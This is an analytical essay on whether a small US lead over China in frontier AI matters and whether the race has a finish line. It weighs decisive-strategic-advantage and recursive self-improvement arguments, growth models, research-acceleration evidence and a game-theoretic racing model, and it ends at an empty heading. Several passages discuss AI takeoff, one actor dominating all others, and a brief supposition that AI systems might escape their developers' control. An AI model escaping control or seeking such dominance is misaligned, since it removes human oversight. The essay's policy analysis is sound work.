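# What a small lead in frontier AI is worth, and whether the AI race has a finish line

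## What a lead in frontier AI is and what would count as a finish line

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at a given date. In late 2026, American companies build the most capable models, and Chinese companies are some months behind. People disagree about how much this lead matters, and their disagreement affects American policy on chip exports, data centres and AI regulation.

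American officials usually describe the contest as a race that somebody will win. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) sets a goal of "global dominance" and takes as its model the space race, which it counts as an American victory. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. President Donald Trump replied the next day that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026).

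Anthropic also wants the United States ahead. Its policy paper *2028* (2026) asked for tighter export controls and other measures that might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. But the company objected to the word "race", which can give the false impression of a finish line after which one side has won for good. It expects a continuing contest for advantage. The president and the company both want superiority, meaning that one country stays clearly ahead of its rival, but they describe the contest quite differently.

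### The competitors and what they say

The leading American developers are Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). China's developers include large technology groups such as Alibaba (Qwen) and younger companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Z.ai (GLM), formerly Zhipu. DeepSeek became famous in January 2025, when its R1 model came close to the best American systems with far less computing power than observers had thought necessary. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day.

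Most Chinese developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. This makes the models popular but hard to charge for. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice and is concerned about AI risk.

Both governments take part. Washington restricts the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China. Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and semiconductors, and its AI+ Initiative promotes the use of AI across the economy. Chinese officials publicly reject the American view of the contest. Ambassador Xie Feng said in an interview that he preferred "a race of catching up with one another", and he pointed to a first official AI dialogue between the two countries that September (summarised in ChinaTechNews.com, *China warns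 US against creating 'iron curtain' around AI*, 2026). Beijing has its own reason to talk this way, since it wants the chip restrictions lifted. Its Commerce Ministry accused the United States of seeking a "monopoly of the AI industry" (Los Angeles Times, *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development*, 2026). Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies still thinks that China "very much sees it as a race" (MyJoyOnline, *AI superpower ambitions take centre stage as Trump and Xi meet*).

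Americans who talk about the race also tend to be asking for something. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September 2026 that "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this". The Straits Times' *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race* took the remark as aimed at Americans who oppose data centres near their homes. David Sacks, who had been the White House's adviser on AI until earlier that year, said in June that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead", so that "every month counts". Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* makes clear that he was arguing against an AI regulator modelled on the Food and Drug Administration. In office, however, Sacks had pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's foreign sales, which fits poorly with his claim that every month counts. 80,000 Hours notes that he held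 stakes in 449 AI-related companies at the time, according to the *New York Times*; Sacks says that ethics officials approved.

Companies have the same kind of interests. Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers whose chip supply it wants to cut. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, warned that China was "nanoseconds behind" and proposed selling it more Nvidia chips.

Some observers conclude that the race is largely a way of talking. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), David Edelman, a former White House official, called it "a rationalization of policy" on the American side and thought the idea more deeply rooted in China. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) compares how officials and online publics in both countries discussed DeepSeek. It describes a loop in which officials cite the race to justify spending and restrictions,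 then cite the resulting data centres and export rules as proof that a race is on. This is a good reason to distrust the slogans, but it doesn't settle whether a lead is worth having, because people can exaggerate a real rivalry.

### Four things that people call a lead

A "lead" usually means that one developer has a model that solves harder problems than anyone else's. The size of the lead is the time until a rival has one as good. Officials' estimates vary. In April 2026, Bessent put the American lead at three to six months, according to Curtis in *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race*. Two months later, Sacks said six to nine. 80,000 Hours estimates six and a half months, based on scores on dozens of tests.

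A country can also lead in compute, the computing power (chiefly advanced chips) that developers use to train and run models. People mostly express this lead as a ratio, which depends on what they count. The Freedom Frequency's *America and China* credits the United States with roughly seven times China's capacity. 80,000 Hours puts the ratio at sixteen, and at about fifty for the computing power that each country manufactures. People measure gaps in chip quality in time instead. TrendForce's *China Just 3-6 Months Behind US in AI Models* reports that Sacks, while in office, said China was three to six months behind, and that the White House then explained that he meant models and that Chinese chips were one to two years behind. An advantage in compute does not turn into better models at any fixed rate. If the sixteenfold figure is right, that advantage has produced a lead of about half a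 year in models.

A country can also lead in adoption, which covers how thoroughly its own firms and public services use AI and how much the rest of the world builds on its models. The White House plan attributes the present bottleneck more to slow adoption by large organisations than to a shortage of models. Who leads depends on the measure. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Chinese open models made up 41 per cent of 2025 downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. American companies, however, take most of the revenue. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told MyJoyOnline that China could gain "enormous economic and geopolitical leverage" by making capable AI cheap and ubiquitous, even with the United States ahead at the frontier.

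Finally, there is speed of use, which is how long an army or an industry takes to start relying on a capability that already exists. The White House plan treats this separately and calls for the Defense Department to keep comparing how far American, rival and enemy security services have adopted AI tools. Anthropic expects a government to put a new military capability into the field "in weeks, not years". If that forecast is wrong, a six-month lead in models may end before any soldier has used the better model. In industry, Edelman sees China ahead: "While we are looking for benchmarks, they are wiring the factory floor."

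People often switch between these meanings without noticing. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, collects the usual reasons for thinking that China is winning, including its electricity supply, its engineers and its popular open models. Qian argues that most of them are weak evidence about who will have the best model. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for instance, but without advanced chips it cannot turn the extra power into much useful compute. A better American model is likewise weak evidence about Chinese factories.

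### Looking back and looking ahead

Even a lead in models, the simplest of these to define, can be measured in two ways. Suppose a single score captures capability, and two invented companies, Alder and Birch, reach the scores below. In this example, today is January 2031, so the last two rows are in the future.

| Date | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| July 2030 | 50 | 40 |
| January 2031 (today) | 60 | 50 |
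| July 2031 | 70 | 55 |
| January 2032 | 80 | 60 |

Birch now scores 50, which Alder scored in July 2030. The backward-looking lag is how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level, which here is six months. The forward-looking lag is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. Birch will reach Alder's current score of 60 in January 2032, so the forward-looking lag is twelve months.

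The two lags differ because Birch slows down after today, perhaps for lack of chips. If it had kept its old pace of ten points every half-year, it would have reached 60 in July 2031, and both lags would have been six months. Birch could also have sped up, for instance through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If A(x) and B(x) are the dates on which Alder and Birch reach score x, the lag at that score is B(x) − A(x). The backward-looking lag is this difference at x = 50, the score Birch has just reached, and the forward-looking lag is the difference at x = 60, where B(x) is still a forecast.

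Test scores give the backward-looking number, and nearly every figure in public debate is backward-looking. A government that wants to know how long it has before a rival can do the same thing needs the forward-looking number. That number depends partly on what the leader does, because followers learn from what leaders release. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if it had no American work to follow.

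A lead measured in months also doesn't show how large the difference in ability is. When progress accelerates, the gap in what the models can do widens even if the lag stays at six months.

A country that is behind in models can still field a system first if it puts its models to use faster. Suppose a new military system needs a model that scores at least 60. Alder's country has one in January 2031 but needs eighteen months to bring the system into service, so it isn't ready until July 2032. Birch's country gets its model a year later but needs only three months, so its system is working in April 2032, three months before that of Alder's country.

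### Finish lines and milestones

A finish line here means a capability level whose first holder could keep its advantage permanently. Reaching a target first, as in the moon landing, is not enough. According to Axios' *AI's global race in the dark*, the Soviet Union put the first human into space, the United States was first on the moon, and both then gave up further human exploration for decades. The space race, the White House's favourite comparison for the AI race, therefore had a clear end but gave the winner no lasting hold over the loser.

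Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do practically any mental task a human can, is the target American laboratories name most often. It is a poor finish line by itself because companies define it differently, and Edelman doubts that anyone will get "some big memo" when it arrives. More importantly, the contest continues if a rival builds its own AGI six months later.

A capability would count as a finish line if it stopped rivals from following, or let the leader pull away faster than they could follow. One candidate is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research faster. A small lead might grow with every round. Another candidate is a decisive strategic advantage, which is large enough for one actor to dominate all others if it chose to. That actor could halt its rivals' programmes by force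 or threat.

By this definition, the official slogans are vague. Trump has not explained what winning means. Bessent came closest to describing a finish line when he spoke of China "pulling away" until the American defence budget no longer mattered. Sacks's "every month counts" would make sense both just before a finish line and in an endless contest where each month of advantage has some value.

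Three positions cover most of the debate:

- A finish line exists, and superiority decides who reaches it.
- No finish line exists, but a lead of months or a year is still valuable. Anthropic's paper takes roughly this view.
- No finish line exists and small leads are worth little, so parity, in which rivals have roughly equal capability, is tolerable. Axios came close to this in calling the American edge "largely meaningless" on the ground that innovations spread so quickly.

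The Harvard economist Jason Furman, in Homeland Security Newswire's *Who'll Win AI Race?*, denies that there is a finish line. He compares frontier models to cars that go from 300 to 500 miles an hour, a gain that matters to racing drivers and almost nobody else. In AI, he thinks the gain matters for cybersecurity and some cutting-edge research. On that view, a lead could be very valuable in one field and nearly worthless in another.

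Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and no one had a clear answer. An answer would need evidence on how long a lead lasts and what the leader can do with it in the meantime. If the race has a finish line, crossing it first would make the lead permanent.

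## Theoretical arguments for and against a finish line

### From a head start to a decisive advantage

The best-known argument that a finish line exists comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he defined a decisive strategic advantage as a level of technological and other advantages that would let its holder achieve "complete world domination". He argued that whether the leading project gains this advantage depends on how its head start compares with the length of the takeoff, the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms the best human minds at almost everything.

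Suppose one developer leads another by six months. If the takeoff lasts six weeks, the leader finishes it four and a half months before the rival begins. If it lasts five years, the rival begins when the leader is only a tenth of the way through, so their takeoffs mostly overlap. Bostrom thought that a takeoff of days or weeks would almost certainly leave one project far ahead of all others for a while, and that in a takeoff lasting decades, no project would be likely to get far ahead. A takeoff of months or a few years could produce either outcome.

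In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom described the speed of the takeoff as effort divided by recalcitrance. Effort is the work that goes into improving the system, weighted by how intelligently it is applied. Recalcitrance is how hard the next improvement is to find. Once the AI does most of the research itself, effort grows with the AI's own ability, which is called recursive self-improvement. Recalcitrance may grow too, because researchers find the easy improvements first. Much of the argument since 2014 has been about which grows faster.

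Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied this reasoning to the United States and China in a 2024 series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. (He has since started an investment fund that bets on AI.) The chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* compares a lead in AI to the American-led coalition's lead over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the coalition, which he estimates was 20 to 30 years ahead in military technology, defeated it in a 100-hour ground war, losing 31 tanks and destroying more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligent researchers to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, which would make a lead of one to three years as decisive as the coalition's. If AI systems repeatedly improve themselves and cause a rapid intelligence explosion, he finds it plausible that "a lead of mere months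 could be decisive".

The claim about months needs stronger assumptions than the claim about years. If a century of progress takes a decade, technology is advancing at ten times the normal pace. A lead of two or three years is then worth 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress, the size of the gap in the Gulf War, but a lead of six months is worth only five. For six months to be worth 20 to 30 years, military technology would have to advance 40 to 60 times faster than normal. Aschenbrenner doesn't defend a figure that high. He argues instead that the first superintelligent systems would be dangerous before anyone had deployed them widely, for example because they could paralyze a rival's armed forces by hacking them.

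Put together, the argument for a finish line runs like this:

1. AI systems become good enough to do most AI research.
2. Better systems then do the research faster, and progress accelerates.
3. The leader goes through the fastest stretch before its rival gets there, so a lead of months becomes a very large difference in capability.
4. The leader turns that difference into military or economic power before the rival catches up.
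5. It uses the power to keep the rival from ever catching up.

Without the last step, the leader has a large advantage for a while and then loses it. Aschenbrenner wrote that being months behind "could mean being permanently left behind". Whether the loss is permanent depends on what the leader does while it is ahead.

### What a fixed lag is worth under different kinds of growth

The third step is partly arithmetic. If the follower reaches each level of capability exactly L months after the leader, and the leader's capability at time t is C(t), then the follower's is C(t − L). The leader's advantage can be written as the ratio C(t) / C(t − L).

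Under exponential growth, capability doubles every d months, and the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's stays at 2^(L/d), where L is the lag in months. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes successfully half the time. Using 3.6 months for d and a lag of six months, the ratio is 2^(6/3.6), or about 3.2. If the leader's time horizon were 27 hours, the follower's would be about 8.5 hours. A year later, the leader would be at 272 hours and the follower at 86. The difference in hours would be ten times larger, but the ratio would still be about 3.2.

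Hyperbolic growth is faster, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before. The simplest formula for the leader's capability is C = 1/(T − t), where t is the current date and T is the date at which the formula reaches infinity. A follower that lags by L has capability 1/(T − t + L), so the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's is 1 + L/(T − t). With a six-month lag, this ratio is 1.25 at 24 months before T, 2 at 6 months, and 7 at 1 month.

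Under linear growth, capability rises by the same amount each month, so a fixed lag matters less over time. The table compares the three kinds of growth. In the linear column, the leader starts 24 months before T with 12 units of capability and gains one unit a month.

| Months left until T | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 1.25 |
| 12 | 1.33 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
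| 6 | 1.25 | 3.2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.22 | 3.2 | 3 |
| 1 | 1.21 | 3.2 | 7 |

The hyperbolic leader starts with the smallest advantage, and its advantage exceeds the exponential leader's only in the last three months. A modest gap today is therefore weak evidence against a finish line. The formula also expresses Bostrom's comparison, because the ratio depends only on the lag divided by the time left. A leader only one month ahead would reach the same sevenfold advantage, but not until five days before T.

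All three curves follow one equation, dC/dt = kC^p, in which the speed of progress depends on the capability already reached. Linear growth has p = 0, exponential growth has p = 1, and the hyperbola above has p = 2. For any p greater than 1, the formula reaches infinity on a definite date. Exponential growth already includes the feedback of AI speeding up AI research, because a system twice as capable makes progress twice as fast. This feedback alone therefore doesn't mean that the leader is pulling away, though people often conclude that it does. The ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's rises only if doubling capability more than doubles the speed of progress.

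Real growth can't reach infinity, and a ceiling changes the result. Suppose physical limits stop the hyperbolic leader one month before T, when it is seven times as capable as the follower. Three months later it is four times as capable, and three months after that the follower reaches the same ceiling. The leader is far ahead for the first few of those six months. If it does nothing in that time to hold the follower back, the two end up level.

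The assumption that the follower repeats the leader's path is also artificial. A follower that copies will catch up sooner, and one that is short of chips will fall further behind. It is also unclear what C should measure. A model with three times the time horizon is not three times as powerful in military or economic terms. The choice of unit even determines which curve applies. Progress that is exponential in hours can look linear on another index, though the advantage it gives in a war or a market is the same. The equation can show when a lead in capability grows, but how much power that lead brings needs separate evidence.

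### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Full recursive self-improvement, with no people involved, has not happened. Anthropic writes in *When AI builds itself* that "We are not there yet." It reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025, but more code doesn't necessarily mean more progress. The useful question is how much AI now speeds up its own development, and whether that effect is growing.

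METR's time horizons are the longest-running evidence. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and have models attempt the same tasks. They estimate the task length at which a model's success rate falls to half. The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. Measurements at this length are rough. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explained that the estimate for one model ranged from 5 to 66 hours.

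These figures rule out the simplest hyperbola. In March 2025 METR put the long-run doubling time at about seven months. If each later doubling had taken half as long as the one before, all the doublings together would have taken fourteen months, and time horizons would have reached infinity around May 2026. The fall in the doubling time from seven months to 3.6 could still reflect a milder form of faster-than-exponential growth, or a single switch to a steeper exponential. *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, by the research group Epoch AI, gives some support to the switch, because progress on several measures sped up at about the time reasoning models arrived in 2024. These models work through a problem step by step before they answer. Epoch AI warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks with answers that are hard to check.

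Time horizons measure how fast models improve but not why. METR investigated the cause in a separate study of Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, interviewing staff and examining the company's data on training, computing power and unreleased models. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, models had improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR credited AI with roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration but called that number very uncertain. If the 80 per cent is right and the overall pace has doubled, Anthropic's models would be improving at about 1.2 times the earlier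 rate without AI assistance.

This is the best direct evidence that the feedback exists, but it is hard to check. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, and that co-founder Sam McCandlish said publishing it might give others "a road map" for going faster. Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time, so it stood to gain from appearing to move fast. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to their models.

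In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model put their own productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because faster individuals don't make a whole company faster in proportion. The company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before, so if the employees were right about themselves, something other than the speed of each person's work must be limiting how much AI speeds up its own development. One candidate is the wait for experiments to run on a limited number of chips.

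OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents, meaning AI systems that carry out multi-step work on their own, completed 46 per cent of the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, up from 23 per cent in March. They completed 35 per cent of tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but 25 per cent of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. A success rate of about half on tasks of two to four hours implies a time horizon of a few hours in real research, against METR's 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. The two organisations measured different things, but the gap is a reason not to read a time horizon as a forecast of automated research.

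*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests models' judgement separately from their coding. The model describes an experiment in words, a separate coding agent (the same one in every run) carries it out, and the model reads the results and decides what to try next. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on a single H100, an Nvidia AI chip. The eight tasks cover subjects such as choosing training data and defending models against hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to do the same job with the same coding agent, and used the best human attempt on each task as the standard. A model's multiplier measures how much less computing it needs than the expert to reach a given score. If the expert took 40 hours and the model takes 20, the multiplier is two.

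Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with an interval of 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. Since December 2025 the best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before then. This looks like the kind of acceleration that the finish-line argument depends on. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model, the probability that better research judgement alone would set off a runaway improvement rose from 51 to 88 per cent, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They describe the substitution as naive, and it rests on less than a year of data from eight tasks.

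Their other measure, which compared final scores regardless of the computing used, showed no acceleration. Scores relative to the experts had doubled every 14.6 months throughout. So models reach expert-level results much sooner than they did a year ago, but their final results are improving at the same rate as before. A leader needs both speed and better final results to pull away from its rivals. The final scores may understate what the models could do, because cheaper experiments would let a company run more of them, and it could spend far more than a thirtieth of an expert's cost. But the tasks were easy to check and gave quick feedback, which probably made the models look more capable than they are.

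Models do worse on open-ended research, where it is often unclear at first whether an idea has worked. A group based mainly at Princeton describes a test of this in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published by AI as Normal Technology. Two teams with unpublished AI papers supplied their research questions, and agents had six days and thousands of dollars to answer them. The teams reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. The agents had proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them after trying them on poor data. They gave up their most ambitious targets within a day, never changed course after that, and left more than half of their budget for AI use unspent. Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. But a benchmark with a clear score would tend to miss failures of this kind.

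These results support a weak form of the argument's second step. AI has sped up AI research, substantially at one company, and most clearly where a computer can check the answer. None of the studies shows that p is greater than 1. Chips, money and staff also grew rapidly during the exponential growth of recent years, so AI's own feedback accounts for only part of that growth.

In *Can AI self-improvement overcome diminishing returns?* (October 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam estimated that the feedback from AI improving AI would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself, meaning that each gain in AI would lead to another of the same proportion without extra people or chips. Naam still expects very fast progress, and concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. Ho and Whitfill of Epoch AI think that both sides of this debate rely on shakier data and assumptions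 than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve them.

### Why the leader might never get far enough ahead

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) dispute the fifth step. "Short of preemptive conquest of a peaceful competitor," they write, "there is no finish line". They argue that past weapons gave their inventors a temporary advantage and then spread to every country that could build them. For an AI lead to last, they say, the leader would have to conquer its rival, destroy the rival's ability to do AI research and monitor it forever, or threaten annihilation credibly enough to force it into permanent submission.

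Aschenbrenner would accept much of that description of crossing the finish line, since he expects superintelligence to let its owner destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they can fire. Arbel and Tokson doubt that even very advanced AI could do this to China, and they think officials should tell voters if this is what they mean by "winning". Their case for telling voters holds whether or not such a strike is possible, but it is weaker as an argument that no finish line exists, because a catastrophic strike could still end the race.

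They also doubt the second step, arguing that diminishing returns are normal in technology and that the final limits on AI are likely to be hardware, industrial capacity and electricity, where American developers may not have the advantage. They cite scaling laws, the measured relationships between the resources that go into a model and its performance. Performance rises with the logarithm of those resources, so each equal gain takes a multiple of the resources the previous one took. This is a sound reason to doubt that adding chips will bring runaway growth. It is a weaker reason to doubt that self-improvement will, because self-improvement works partly by finding methods that need fewer chips for the same result.

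Arbel and Tokson predict that followers will soon catch up with the leader, but they allow that a durable lead could emerge if self-improvement had exponential returns. They concede too much, since the ratio between a leader and a follower on the same exponential curve stays fixed. The exception should be for growth that is faster than exponential. Exponential growth doesn't support their prediction either, unless the followers copy the leader or the leader slows down.

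In 2024 China added roughly a third as much generating capacity as the whole American grid has, not more than the whole grid, as they write. Aschenbrenner's claim that China built about one American grid over a decade is closer to the truth, and even that pace leaves China well placed if power becomes the limit. For now, as Qian argued, China lacks the advanced chips to turn the extra power into useful compute.

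In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) question the third step. They imagine AI capability as a series of levels. People who favour racing seem to assume that the first actor to reach some level gains a decisive advantage over everyone below it, even a rival just one level down. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it at least as plausible that no single level gives this advantage. An actor at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. In that case, an actor's advantage would depend on the size of its lead, not on reaching a given level first.

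This objection is strong if takeoff is slow. In a fast takeoff, the distance between the leader and its rival could grow from one rung to fifteen, as happens late in hyperbolic growth. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept this, but give reasons to think the leader would struggle even then. A rival could steal the leading model, or sabotage or attack the data centres that run it. An intelligence explosion would also make it more likely that people lose control of their AI, so a country could get through the takeoff first and still have no decisive strategic advantage, because its systems would not obey it.

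Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a payoff table to show what follows for policy. In the standard case for racing, a country that races alone scores 4, two countries that both hold back score 3 each, two that both race score 2 each, and a country that holds back while its rival races scores 0. Racing is then the better choice whatever the rival does. They lower the score for a mutual race to 1, because of the dangers, and the score for racing alone to 3, because the decisive advantage may never come. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

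By their own numbers, though, racing is still never the worse choice. If the rival holds back, racing and restraint both yield 3, and if the rival races, racing yields 1 and restraint 0. Doubts about the finish line therefore reduce the value of winning but don't make restraint safe. Their case for restraint depends on their further claim that a country can influence whether its rival races.

### A lead that compounds without a finish line

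Anthropic's *2028* paper takes a position between these two. The company denies that there is a finish line but thinks that having a lead can help a country extend it. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which use compute, so a country with more compute finds more improvements. Better algorithms then get more out of every chip. The company expects this effect to strengthen as models take over more of the research, until "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage" and then into a durable lead.

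The TasteVal results are consistent with part of this argument. In Jaffe and Sherburn's test, a model with a multiplier of two does as much in one hour of computing as the human standard does in two hours. The developer with the best model therefore gets more research from each chip, and if it also has more chips, the two advantages multiply. Anthropic expects the advantage in chips to be large. It cites an analysis in which Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, produces 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027.

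The evidence so far fits the theory less well. If compute compounds into algorithms, a large and lasting advantage in compute should have produced a growing lead in models, but the American lead is still only months. Chinese developers smuggle chips, rent computing in other countries and train on the outputs of American models, and Anthropic thinks this has cancelled the advantage. That may be right, but it makes the theory hard to test, because a small lead could mean either that compounding is weak or that these workarounds have offset it.

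The company sets out two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States has closed the channels. Its models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing, so China can't match the American releases of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. American firms supply most of the world's AI, their customers' governments join the coalition that sets the rules, and the United States attracts talent and allies. In the other, the United States has left the channels open or loosened the export controls. Chinese models are a few months behind and slightly worse, but China puts them to use faster in its economy and armed forces. Huawei and Alibaba data centres running cheap, adequate models have spread across poorer countries, and China's military hackers have got into more of the world's infrastructure.

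The exponential formula gives an idea of how a lead of 12 to 24 months would differ from today's. With time horizons doubling every 3.6 months, a six-month lag means a 3.2-fold gap in time horizon, a 12-month lag a 10-fold gap, and a 24-month lag a gap of about 100-fold. Gaps this large don't require runaway growth. A lead of 12 to 24 months might be worth a great deal even if it never became permanent, provided the extra capability is useful and the leader can use it within a year or two.

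Anthropic's optimistic scenario is hard to reconcile with its rejection of the finish line. The company describes a cycle in which the lead strengthens the coalition and the coalition strengthens the lead. If nothing interrupts this cycle, the follower never catches up, and the first country to enter it has in effect won. Anthropic doesn't explain what would stop it. Diminishing returns, a ceiling on progress, or a Chinese chip industry that catches up might, but each would also reduce the value of the lead Anthropic wants to secure.

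### The premises each position needs

The case for a finish line depends on several premises all being true. Growth has to be faster than exponential and stay that way long enough for the leader to open a decisive gap before growth reaches a limit. The follower must fail to close that gap by copying, theft or sabotage. The leader must turn capability into power while keeping control of its own systems, and must be willing to use that power. Someone who gives each of four such premises a 70 per cent chance, and treats them as independent, should give the whole case a 24 per cent chance. The premises aren't really independent, because a very fast takeoff would leave a rival less time to respond but would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its systems.

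Sceptics need only one of these steps to fail, so their position is easier to defend. But the absence of a finish line doesn't show that a temporary lead is worth little, as they sometimes infer. Arbel and Tokson, for example, say that holding the lead for a time brings "only minimal rewards", although elsewhere they call an American lead worth having. The rewards are minimal only if little of importance happens in the months before the follower catches up, and growth curves can't show whether that is true.

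Anthropic's argument does not depend on runaway growth. It assumes that China's current lag is artificially short, so tighter controls would lengthen it, and that better models have uses that pay off within 12 to 24 months. If Chinese developers can keep learning from American models whatever the US government does, the lead will stay at a few months and the company's first scenario will not begin.

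## Models and war games on whether a lead makes racing safer

Even a one-year lead might be worth having if the leader uses it to be careful. A developer that is months ahead can take some of that time to test a model, or to find out why the last one misbehaved, and still finish first. A developer with a rival close behind has to choose between doing that work and staying ahead. This reason for wanting a lead differs from Aschenbrenner's, which is the power it brings.

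### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turned the idea into a small mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and picks a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. If the winning team picked safety level s, its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

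A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a working AI and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If another team succeeds, its payoff is 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins when e = 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. When all teams know one another's capabilities, the most capable team always wins. Its safety level is Δ/e, capped at 1, where Δ is its lead over the second-ranked team.

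For example, suppose an invented company, Alder, leads its rival, Birch, by Δ and chooses safety level s. To win, Birch would have to choose a safety level below s − Δ, so its payoff would be less than s − Δ. If Birch lets Alder win, its payoff is s(1 − e). Birch therefore lets Alder win as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. Alder chooses the highest safety level that meets this condition.

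Suppose enmity is 0.5. If Alder's capability is 1.5 and Birch's is 1.4, the gap is 0.1, Alder's safety level is 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. Birch could win only with a safety level below 0.1, which would get it less than the 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 it gets by letting Alder win. If Alder raised its safety level to 0.3, Birch could win with a safety level just under 0.2. That beats the 0.15 it would get by letting Alder win, so it would overtake. But if Birch's capability is only 1.1, the gap is 0.4, Alder can raise its safety level to 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls to 20 per cent.

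| Alder's lead (Δ) | Chance of disaster, enmity 0.5 | Chance of disaster, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 90% |
| 0.4 | 20% | 60% |
| 0.8 | 0% | 20% |

So in this model a larger lead makes the race safer, but hostility reduces the benefit. Only the follower's hostility matters, because the leader cuts its precautions only to stop the follower from overtaking.

More competitors raise the risk of disaster. With µ and e both equal to 1 and all capabilities public, the chance of disaster is on average 67 per cent for two teams and 83 per cent for five, because the top two of five teams tend to be closer in capability than two teams competing alone. Knowing more about capabilities also raises the risk, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. With two teams, µ = 2 and e = 1, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows either team's capability, 33 per cent if each knows only its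 own, and 42 per cent if all capabilities are public. A team that can see a rival just behind it knows that dropping a few precautions will decide the race.

Much of this follows from the assumptions. The model has a finish line because the first AI decides everything. Safety always trades off against speed at the same rate. The leader always puts its spare capability into safety because the model includes no other use for it, but a real company could use its lead to earn money or get further ahead.

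The gap in the formula is also the gap to the next team, whatever its country. Anthropic's closest competitor is OpenAI, so an American lead over China does little to let Anthropic relax unless the American companies also stop racing each other.

### Cheating, fear and falling behind

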